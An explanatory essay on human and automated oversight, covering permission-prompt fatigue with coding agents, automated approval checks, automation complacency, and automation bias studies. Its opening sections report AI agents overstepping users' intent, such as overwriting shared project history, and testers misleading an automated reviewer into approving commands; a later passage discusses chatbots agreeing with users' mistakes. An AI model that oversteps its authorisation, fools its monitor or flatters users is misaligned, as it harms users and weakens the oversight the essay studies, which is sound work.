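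Programmers' accounts suggest that they choose which requests to check closely. Of 107 people who answered the permission questions in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimmed and 20.6 percent approved by default (they could pick more than one answer). About three quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. This is a sensible use of limited attention if the prompt makes clear which requests would do these things, but a command such as "python3 setup.py" doesn't make that clear.

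### Letting software approve instead

By the time Anthropic changed the default, many users had stopped reviewing commands individually. In June 2026, 5 percent of active users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing anything that started with "python". A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. For these users, an automated check replaced very little human review.

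The check is itself a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk it into approving something. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans toward blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about anything the first flags. In an early test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 percent. They missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 30 percent.

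In most of the misses the engineers examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a pull request without meaning to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Users can judge this better than software because they know what they meant. The 1,053 testers had little chance to use that advantage because they weren't working on their own projects, so the experiment may understate how much an attentive project owner would help.

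OpenAI's reviewer checks only the actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work freely. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, and the reviewer approves 713 of the other 720. It refuses seven; the agent finds a safer route in four of those cases, and the user hears about the other three. In tests on invented cases of overstepping, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent. OpenAI's own testers also misled it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee.

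Evidence from real use supports the experiment's result but is weaker. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their work or their caution.

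Outside tests are scarcer. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested the first version of Anthropic's check in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Yan cites a benchmark on which automated permission systems missed some oversteps when requests were deliberately ambiguous. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the check is better than constant approvals but points out that it still misses 11 percent, and would like more independent confirmation. Willison would rather run agents where they can't reach anything valuable, which limits the damage no matter who or what approves their actions.

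Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code also returns to manual approval when the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A user who may not have watched the agent for hours then takes over after it has repeatedly tried something risky. Bainbridge described the same kind of handover in industrial plants.

### Whether agents wear down their overseers

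Mitchell and colleagues argue that fatigue is part of a larger problem, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to judge its actions as well as finish their own work. Repeated approvals dull their attention, and because the agent does the work, they get less practice at looking for evidence and questioning conclusions. They are then less able to judge the next action.

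Training could make this worse, because companies use people's reactions to train and evaluate their systems. A tired overseer is likely to approve a confident plan that is easy to skim. If the company counts that approval as a success, training will favour more plans of that kind, which future overseers will find even easier to approve without scrutiny. Salerno and colleagues see a similar risk in tools that learn a user's preferences from past approvals, since the user may have approved only because they were tired or in a hurry.

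There is less evidence for lasting damage than for fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper draws on other people's research. The fall from 17 to 5 percent within a session fits their account, but a night's sleep might reverse it. A third of the practitioners in Salerno's survey said they had become less careful over time, which could also be a reasonable response to an agent that seldom causes trouble. To show lasting damage, researchers would have to measure the same overseers' catch rates over months.

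Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. There are some signs of adaptation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, so the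 increase doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who object that better tools will solve the problem. But they reply that explanations still depend on an alert reader, and that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session, so employers need measures such as breaks and rotation. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports the objection more strongly than this reply suggests, since better prompts raised the share of unsafe requests refused from 45 to 76 percent. However, the experiment lasted only about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether the improvement would continue through a working day.

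The last objection is that well-aligned agents won't need overseers. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has yet built such agents, and that training on people's preferences can't produce them if the people giving feedback are too tired to notice mistakes. They also recommend automated checks to supplement human review. In Anthropic's experiment, human review instead supplemented automated checks, and it added six commands out of 1,053.

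## Complacency: why people check a trusted system less

Growing trust may be one reason Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Even an alert overseer may stop checking a system that has always been right. Human factors researchers call this automation complacency and have argued for decades about how to recognise it and whether it is a fault.

A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that most research definitions of complacency share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some proper standard requires, and performs visibly worse as a result, by missing a failure or responding late. These definitions leave out smugness, which the word suggests in everyday speech but which nobody can measure. If the benefits office overseer opens only five files a day, we can call that complacent only if we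 know how many files the overseer ought to open and can find a wrong refusal that went out because the overseer opened too few. It is much harder to decide how much checking is enough than to count misses.

### Three jobs at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Automation handled a third job, watching four engine gauges and normally resetting any that showed an abnormal value. Sometimes it failed to reset one, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and step in. Nobody told participants when they had missed a failure.

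In each ten-minute block, 16 gauge readings went wrong. The automation always fixed 14 of them (88 percent) for one group and nine (56 percent) for another. For a third group, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. The third group caught 82 percent of the automation's failures, while the groups whose automation stayed at one level caught only 33 percent. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

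People caught nearly all the failures when the gauges were their only job, however the automation behaved, so they could evidently see a failed gauge. They missed failures when they had other work and the automation's reliability stayed constant. Average reliability doesn't explain the difference, because it was about 72 percent in both the switching and the constant conditions. The switching automation may have kept people alert because they saw it perform badly in every other block.

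Two failures every ten minutes is still far more than any airline would accept from an autopilot, so in 1996 Robert Molloy and Parasuraman ran an experiment in which the automation failed only once in a session. People who had other tasks to do at the same time missed the failure more often than people who only had to watch, and they missed it more often when it came late in the session. The position of the gauges doesn't seem to cause complacency. In 1997 two groups of researchers moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, where people could hardly avoid seeing them, and complacency persisted.

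### The *Royal Majesty*, June 1995

A similar failure grounded the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* on its way from St George's, Bermuda, to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Within about an hour of departure, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which works out a position from the ship's speed and heading without accounting for wind or current. It chirped for about a second and then showed the letters "DR" in small type. The autopilot kept steering by the estimated position, and over more than 30 hours the ship drifted far off its route.

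The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took the figures from the same GPS receiver. A separate, working radio navigation system on the bridge would have revealed the error. Near Nantucket, the chief officer saw a radar target about where a buoy should have been and took it for that buoy. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain it had appeared. On the evening of 10 June, the ship ran onto a shoal about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody died or was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

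In its letter to the cruise line, *Safety Recommendation* (1997), the NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system as part of the probable cause. It also blamed the company, which had not trained its officers properly in using the system.

The grounding fits the three-part definition well. The officers were monitoring an automated system, good seamanship required them to compare its position with an independent source, and the harm was obvious. But the equipment made the GPS failure very easy to miss, because it gave only a one-second chirp followed by two small letters, nearly the opposite of the obvious failure that Bainbridge wanted. An alarm that kept sounding until somebody answered it would probably have prevented the grounding, even if the same officers had trusted GPS just as much.

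### Moved attention or misplaced belief

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to how people divide their attention. A person with several jobs tends to favour the ones done by hand over the one that the automation handles. Eye-tracking data support this. In 2005 Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman found that people who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that would have revealed them. Bagheri and Jamieson's *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes repeating the 1993 experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker. Participants whose automation was constantly 88 percent reliable looked at the gauges significantly less than everyone else and caught the smallest share of failures.

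"Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem", the 2019 paper that named the problem, accepts these findings but attributes the neglect to people's trust in the machine. It therefore classifies complacency as a problem of attitude.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. This attitude is separate from the act of checking. An overseer may distrust the benefits software and still leave most files unopened because there are 1,000 of them. Another may trust it completely and open every file because a manager is watching.

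The 1993 results suggest that complacency needs both competing work and steady automation. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly everything, although their automation gave them as much reason for trust. People with switching automation caught 82 percent, although they were as busy as those who had competing work and steady automation. Neither result shows what participants believed, so the results don't settle whether steady automation leads to complacency by changing people's beliefs.

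An experiment could test this by changing only what people believe. The researchers would tell half the participants that the automation often fails and the other half that it seldom does, then give everyone the same automation and other tasks. If the first group looked at the gauges much more, the 2019 group would be right that belief directs attention. The researchers could then make the joystick task harder without changing what they tell participants. If people looked at the gauges less but reported the same trust, the extra work would be shifting their attention without changing their attitude.

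In 2007 Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people who trusted automation more monitored it less well. This seems to support the attitude account, but poor monitoring could also produce high trust, because people who seldom check a system see few of its failures. To distinguish the two effects, the researchers would have to measure trust before the first failure.

The answer would help an employer choose a remedy. If overseers check less because they believe the system is reliable, the benefits office should tell them how many mistakes its audits find. If other work alone draws their attention away, the office should take some of that work off them, since they would still neglect the files even if they knew the error rate.

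### When not looking makes sense

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that people who seldom check a reliable system may be doing what they should. Checking takes time away from other work, so a sensible person looks most often where trouble is likely or serious, and only occasionally at a part that rarely fails. Even on the best possible schedule, they will sometimes be looking elsewhere when that part fails. A miss doesn't prove that the person checked too little, so researchers who infer complacency from misses may be criticising good judgement. "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator," Moray and Inagaki wrote, in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. They suspected that poor design was often at fault instead.

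A simple rule captures the reasoning. Let p be the chance that something has gone wrong, L the loss that a look would avoid, and C the cost of looking. The overseer should look when

p × L > C.

Suppose the benefits software gets 1 claim in 1,000 wrong, each wrong decision does $5,000 of harm, and checking a claim takes $10 of staff time. Checking 1,000 claims would then cost $10,000 and prevent, on average, one $5,000 loss. An overseer who checked none of them would catch no errors, but the office and its claimants together would be $5,000 better off than if every claim were checked.

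Checking pays only if the chance of an error is above 10/5,000, or 1 in 500. The software described earlier was 98 percent reliable, so it got 1 claim in 50 wrong. At that rate, each check would be worth $100 on average, and the overseer should check every claim if there is time.

By the same reasoning, some of the programmers who approve an agent's commands without reading them may be making a reasonable choice. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people spent about 33 seconds on a prompt that spelled out the consequences. If a bad command would destroy eight hours of work, reading every prompt at that pace saves time only if more than about 1 in 870 contains such a command. This assumes that the programmer would always spot the danger. A command that could delete a customer's records would justify far more reading.

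Drivers seem to follow something like this rule without calculating. Jokinen et al. (2021), in *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*, argue that drivers who are also using a device in the car switch between driving and the device by considering the probable consequences, rather than by fixed rules. They cite a model in which drivers look away from the road for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the traffic.

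A driver who looks away too long sees at once that the car has drifted, but the overseer of a reliable system gets much less feedback and may have the wrong value for p. Suppose the software gets 1 claim in 100 wrong, but the overseer believes it is 1 in 1,000. Checking a claim costs $10 and is worth $50, but the overseer values it at only $5 and so doesn't check. This is an attitudinal problem, even though the overseer has applied the rule correctly to the mistaken figure.

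Someone who rarely checks will also struggle to discover the mistake. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 500, the overseer would have to examine about 1,500 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. Six months without a reported problem do not provide that evidence if nobody opened the files. Participants in the gauge experiments faced the same difficulty, because they learned about failures only by catching them.

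The person who checks a decision sometimes doesn't bear the loss if it is wrong. The overseer makes the effort of opening a file, but the decorator goes without money if the refusal is wrong. An overseer who counts only that effort and the small risk of a reprimand may rationally check less than the office or the decorator would want. Moray and Inagaki's argument is therefore strongest when overseers know the error rate and bear the consequences of a miss.

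If a fault persists until someone finds it, the chance that one is present grows with the time since the last check. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting in any hour, and the loss and cost are the same as before. A check after one hour is worth about $5, but a check after three hours is worth about $15, which is more than it costs. So people have good reason to check a highly reliable system less often, but seldom to stop checking it entirely.

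The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had more than 30 hours in which to compare their GPS position with the other navigation system, which would have taken a minute or so. If that minute cost $10, the comparison was worth making as long as it had more than a 1 in 700,000 chance of preventing a $7 million accident. An officer could rationally have compared the two systems less often than every five minutes, but going the whole voyage without an effective comparison can't be justified in the same way.

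### How often people should have looked

Moray and Inagaki's objection also suggests that a proper test for complacency would compare how people check a system with the best possible schedule for checking it. Moray later called people complacent if they check less often than this schedule, eutectic if they match it, and sceptical if they check more often. Bagheri and Jamieson worked out such a schedule for the simulation with the joystick, pumps and gauges.

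They assumed that a person can look at only one display at a time and that each look lasts one second. If x, y and z are the looks per second at the gauges, the aircraft and the fuel tanks, then x + y + z can't exceed 1. They measured how much performance on each job drops when someone looks less often by having people look at a display to the beat of a metronome. They scored each job from 0, for perfect performance, to 1, for missing every automation failure, keeping the aircraft outside the rectangle the whole time, or always having the fuel at the wrong level. They then calculated which division of looks gave the lowest total score.

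The best schedule had people look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. It was almost identical whether the automation fixed 88 percent of the faults or 56 percent, because each failed gauge stayed wrong for ten seconds, however rare failures were. If one glance is enough to recognise a failure, a person who looks every ten seconds will catch them all, and a person who looks every 30 seconds will catch a third, whether there are two failures in a block or seven.

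Bagheri and Jamieson then compared the schedule with the eye movements from their repeat of the 1993 experiment. People whose automation was always 88 percent reliable looked at the gauges significantly less often than the ideal. People whose automation switched between levels of reliability were close enough to the ideal that the difference could be chance. This is better evidence of complacency than a count of misses, because the researchers had a standard for how often people should look.

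But the group with the most reliable automation didn't stay complacent. Its checking got worse over the first three ten-minute blocks, then improved, and by the eighth block was about as good as everyone else's. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which other researchers expect to grow with long experience of a reliable system. That conclusion seems too strong, because people who check too little for half an hour before correcting themselves have still been complacent during that time. The result does count against the idea that a system's good record inevitably makes people check it less and less.

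The schedule also depends on a choice that Moray and Inagaki could dispute. Bagheri and Jamieson scored the share of failures that people missed, so missing both of two failures counts as much as missing all seven of seven. They had reason to, since they had told participants that the three jobs were equally important. But if every missed failure did the same harm, a glance at the more reliable automation would prevent less than a third as much harm as a glance at the less reliable automation, and the best schedule would include fewer glances at the more reliable one. Participants may have reasoned this way and looked less at gauges that seldom needed attention. If so, they checked too little by the experimenters' standard, but not by their own.

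Even after the group with the most reliable automation had begun checking as well as the others, it still caught a significantly smaller share of failures, so too little checking can't explain all the misses. Its members were apparently looking at the gauges without noticing that something was wrong, much as radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Rarity is a plausible explanation here, since each block contained only two failures for this group. But the study divided only 24 people among four conditions, and other researchers would need to repeat it before anyone relied on this result.

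### Whether the word explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel doubt that researchers should be looking for complacency at all. In *Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004), they call it a folk model, meaning an everyday explanation that only sounds scientific. They argue that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a broad idea into things that researchers can measure. Their criticism fits the definition of complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues took from NASA in 1993. It begins with "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance", which describes one vague state of mind in terms of two others. Aerossurance quotes other definitions that refer to boredom, contentment, overconfidence and a low index of suspicion.

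Dekker and Hollnagel also argue that no evidence can prove a folk model wrong. For example, an investigator may infer from a missed warning that a pilot was complacent, and then use complacency to explain why the pilot missed it. This explanation can't be tested, because the missed warning is the only evidence of complacency.

Their remaining complaint is that people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant for. Aerossurance's examples support this. Investigators and safety bodies have used "complacency" to describe a police helicopter crew that carried on with a demanding night flight in worsening conditions, and an organisation's approach to safety in a case where a soldier died while parachuting. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 percent of the accidents and incidents involving track workers that it examined back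 to 2005. In one near miss in 2015, a team walked back along a line that was open to trains because they had done the same thing safely before lunch. These people may well have been too confident, but none of them was monitoring an automated system, so the gauge experiments provide little evidence about them.

Blaming complacency can also end an investigation too early. Dekker counts complacency among the names people give to human error, and argues that human error needs explaining and is not itself an explanation. On the *Royal Majesty*, an investigator who stopped at complacency would not have asked why the receiver gave such a quiet warning when it lost its signal. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend the criticism to the whole field, which they think treats variation in people's behaviour as a defect. They describe anaesthesia teams who had to rearrange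 a new monitor's display before each operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. People make imperfect systems work through adaptations like this one. Looking away from a reliable display to attend to something more pressing may be another, and it usually does no harm.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the critics in 2008 by defending three related ideas that Dekker and his co-authors had also attacked: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each through people's behaviour, bodily signals and answers to questions, that each is distinct from performance, and that evidence can disprove claims about them.

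Complacency can meet the same conditions if researchers measure checking separately from misses. Bagheri and Jamieson did this with an eye tracker and a standard for how often people should look. Their results supported the charge of complacency in the early blocks and undermined it in the later ones, which shows that evidence can count against the idea. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to study what people do instead of guessing at their states of mind, and the eye-tracking work largely does that.

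Researchers don't put all the blame on overseers. Although Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse", the influences on monitoring that they list include workload and the automation's reliability and consistency, which depend mostly on designers and employers.

The critics' case is much stronger against accident reports. Investigators seldom have a record of where people looked or an agreed standard for how often they should have looked. The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones has proposed that investigators drop the word "complacency" and ask how the person perceived the risk and how much risk they were prepared to accept. An overseer who thinks the software gets 1 claim in 1,000 wrong, when it gets 1 in 100 wrong, has misjudged the risk and needs to see the audit figures. Another may know the true rate and still not open the files, because the overseer faces no consequences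 for a wrong refusal. Audit figures would not change that overseer's behaviour, but a manager who reopened some of the approved files might.

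## Automation bias: how people take wrong advice from AI systems

An overseer who opens every file can see the payment for materials on the bank statement and still approve the software's wrong refusal of the decorator. Researchers call this automation bias. It means following a system's advice, or assuming nothing is wrong because the system raised no alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. It differs from complacency, which concerns how often people check the system's work.

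Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An overseer makes an omission error when they leave a doubtful claim alone because the software, which normally flags such claims, failed to flag it. They make a commission error when they refuse a claim on the software's recommendation, despite a bank statement that supports the claim.

### Simulated flights

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both kinds of error in the late 1990s. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes how 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with a computer aid. The aid monitored the instruments, announced events that needed a response and recommended what to do. The students knew it was very reliable but not perfect, and that the instruments were always right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time,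 compared with 97 percent for students who had only the instruments. Students with the aid also often followed wrong recommendations that the instruments contradicted.

Both groups faced the same events, so the comparison shows that the aid caused the misses, but it can't show how. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report on this line of research, concludes that the omission errors came from having the aid and not from a general tendency toward complacency. But students may have looked at the gauges less because they had an aid, which is what most researchers mean by complacency. Or they may have looked, seen something odd, and taken the aid's silence as a sign that all was well. Students with the aid also did modestly better on the events it handled correctly.

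Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, gave similar problems to professional pilots used to computerised cockpits. The pilots also made both kinds of error. When explaining their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" seeing the instrument readings they would have expected, though those readings had never appeared. Overseers who followed a false warning may therefore sincerely describe evidence that didn't exist when an investigator asks them why.

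### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects people from following wrong AI advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers chose a rating to show with each image and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

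| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right (%) | Correct when the advice was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists did much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. Experience helped most when the suggested rating was too high. In practice, following such advice would mean calling healthy women back for more tests.

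The advice was right for 28 of the 40 test images, or 70 percent. The figures in the table imply that inexperienced radiologists rated about 62 percent of all 40 images correctly and very experienced ones about 71 percent. Copying every suggestion would have given the inexperienced group a better score and the very experienced group a slightly worse one.

The size of the bias is harder to judge because, as Diagnostic Imaging's *New Study AI Bias and Mammography Assessment* notes, nobody read the images without advice. Some of the 12 images may simply have been difficult. A pilot study published in July 2026 by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues included unaided readings, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers first judged mammograms unaided, and six weeks later judged them with a commercial AI tool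 that marked suspicious areas. The study used real mistakes made by the tool. In the 14 cancer cases that the tool had missed, the median reader caught 71 percent of the cancers unaided and 39 percent with the tool.

The tool's false alarms didn't mislead readers in the same way. It had marked something in 14 healthy cases, and readers correctly cleared 39 percent of these with the tool, up from 21 percent without it. In one of these cases, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on their own, but only two did so after seeing the tool's marks. The highest suspicion score among those marks was 35 out of 100, which may have reassured readers because it was low.

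So the readers made more omission errors but not more commission errors. That could be automation bias, but a stricter criterion would produce the same pattern. The readers all read the images unaided first, so their habits may also have changed between the two rounds. Their results on the cancers that the tool had marked would help to tell these explanations apart.

Chen's group also tracked the readers' eyes, which helps answer the question the flight experiments left open. In the cancer cases the tool had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the tool and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was about 4 percent shorter with the tool. These changes are small compared with the fall of 32 percentage points in the cancers caught. The readers apparently looked almost as much with the tool as without it but judged what they saw differently, although an average over the whole image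 could hide a failure to look at the tumour itself.

### Puzzles and diagnoses with a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

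Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It gave a short, confident explanation either way. The first experiment had 359 participants. The third had 450, some of whom earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right.

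| Experiment | Correct with no chatbot (%) | Correct when the chatbot was right (%) | Correct when the chatbot was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, people opened the chatbot for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure overstates how much the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm.

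Wrong answers from the chatbot lower people's accuracy less than right answers raise it. If people responded to the chatbot the same way however accurate it was, access to it would raise their accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36 percent of the time. But people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent without it), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

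With pay and feedback, people rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they received, up from 20 percent. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that motivation reduces surrender. However, pay and feedback improved accuracy even more when people worked alone. When the chatbot was wrong, the unpaid group's accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than when they worked alone, and the paid group's was about 19 points lower. The paid participants could have solved more of the puzzles themselves, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy further. The unaided figures in this experiment rest on one puzzle per person, so the comparison is rough.

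A second experiment, with 485 people, limited some of them to 30 seconds per puzzle. People in that group who used the chatbot at least twice were right 71 percent of the time when the chatbot was right and 12 percent of the time when it was wrong. On the puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot, people with the time limit were right 33 percent of the time.

The term "surrender" is too strong for these results. Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that a person adopted from the chatbot as surrender, and people adopted 73 percent of the wrong answers they saw. Even someone who worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered. People who trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, but they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the chatbot could have influenced their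 trust.

Doctors have shown a similar weakness. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Physicians trained in using AI each diagnosed six written cases, and could consult or ignore the model's advice. One group of 22 received ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations, while a second group of 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 percent and the second about 73 percent. Those scores cover all six cases, so the drop was presumably larger on the three with errors. The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the second group would have done better alone.

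### Whether fluent and agreeable answers make it worse

Shaw and Nave suspect that people treat a chatbot's fluent, confident answers as authoritative and so examine them less. Their experiments didn't test this, because every answer was confident and came with an explanation. Automation bias can also occur without fluent prose, since the mammography ratings were single categories and the flight aid misled students by showing nothing.

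People may also follow wrong advice when they believe it comes from a person. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human colleague. Under both labels, physicians who received inaccurate advice did roughly 40 percent worse than those who received accurate advice. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to defer to an adviser who seems competent.

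Park's readers flagged fewer planted errors when the text sounded confident, so fluent wording probably strengthens automation bias without being necessary for it.

An AI system could also do harm by agreeing with people's mistakes. A person whose first thought is the wrong answer, "10 cents", has a reason to think again if the chatbot gives the correct answer, "5 cents", but none if it also answers "10 cents". Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave the most tempting mistake whenever it was wrong, so it probably agreed with many people's first thoughts. A language model that tends to agree with its user would reinforce such mistakes more often, and would be least useful as a check when the user was mistaken. None of these trials varied agreement separately from correctness. To do so, researchers could record people's first answers, then show some of those who were wrong their own answer and others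 a different wrong answer, and compare how often each group changed its mind.

### When people reject good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion". In one task, people used admissions data to forecast how well MBA students would do, and could rely on a statistical formula or on human judgement. People who had watched the formula make forecasts, including some poor ones, became less willing to rely on it, even if they had seen it outperform a person.

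Anyone who watches a formula for a while will see it fail. If it is right 90 percent of the time, the chance of at least one miss in 20 forecasts is about 88 percent. A person who drops the formula after its first miss will soon rely on their own judgement, which may be wrong far more often.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) suggests that the type of task helps determine whether people show automation bias or algorithm aversion. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an engine is on fire. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best method makes many visible mistakes. Feedback may also matter, since Dietvorst's participants saw the formula's errors, whereas radiologists in the mammography experiments had to find the system's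 errors themselves.

However, seeing an AI system make errors doesn't always discourage people from following its advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received pay and feedback got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rejected more of the wrong answers and followed slightly more of the right ones (92 percent, compared with 88 percent). The use of puzzles may explain the difference, because people can check an answer of 5 cents by adding up the prices, but can't check a forecast until the event happens.

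Doctors may also fail to use good advice from AI systems. Lifespan Research Institute's *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning* describes a trial in which half of the doctors could consult ChatGPT about difficult cases. Doctors with the chatbot scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while the model alone scored a median of 92 percent. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions, or they may have asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did when they tested it alone.

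Companies face the same problem when employees adjust computer forecasts. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. Small adjustments tended to make the forecasts worse, probably because people were reacting to noise. Large adjustments, especially downward ones, helped more often, since people usually made them for a definite reason, such as the loss of a customer. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a longer study also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, review similar findings on pricing and stock control. Human changes often reduce performance overall, but they can improve it when the person has information that the program lacks, as when store managers took account of the cost of handling goods in the shop.

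### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, and staff at its child-abuse hotline have had to decide how far to trust the tool's forecasts. It draws on records from dozens of public programmes, including jails, probation and mental health services, according to Scientific American. For each call, the tool estimates how likely the children are to be reported again or removed from home, and shows a score from 1 to 20. The screener, who has also heard the caller's report, decides whether the county should investigate. If the estimated risk of removal is 18 or higher, the tool flags the case, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

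The journalist and political scientist Virginia Eubanks visited the call centre that November, sat with a screener and studied the records of two families. In *A Child Abuse Prediction Model Fails Poor Families* (2018), she reported that screeners had asked to be able to go back and change their own risk ratings after seeing the tool's score, which suggested that they considered the tool less fallible than themselves. By her account, the staff were learning to match the tool, although the county had meant it only to inform them.

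A software error later made it possible to test this. Some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown some screeners the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that staff saw up to December 2017 with the scores the tool should have shown. Staff did not simply match the score, because they investigated cases with the same displayed score more often when that score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that the tool had scored too low and about 30 percent of the rest.

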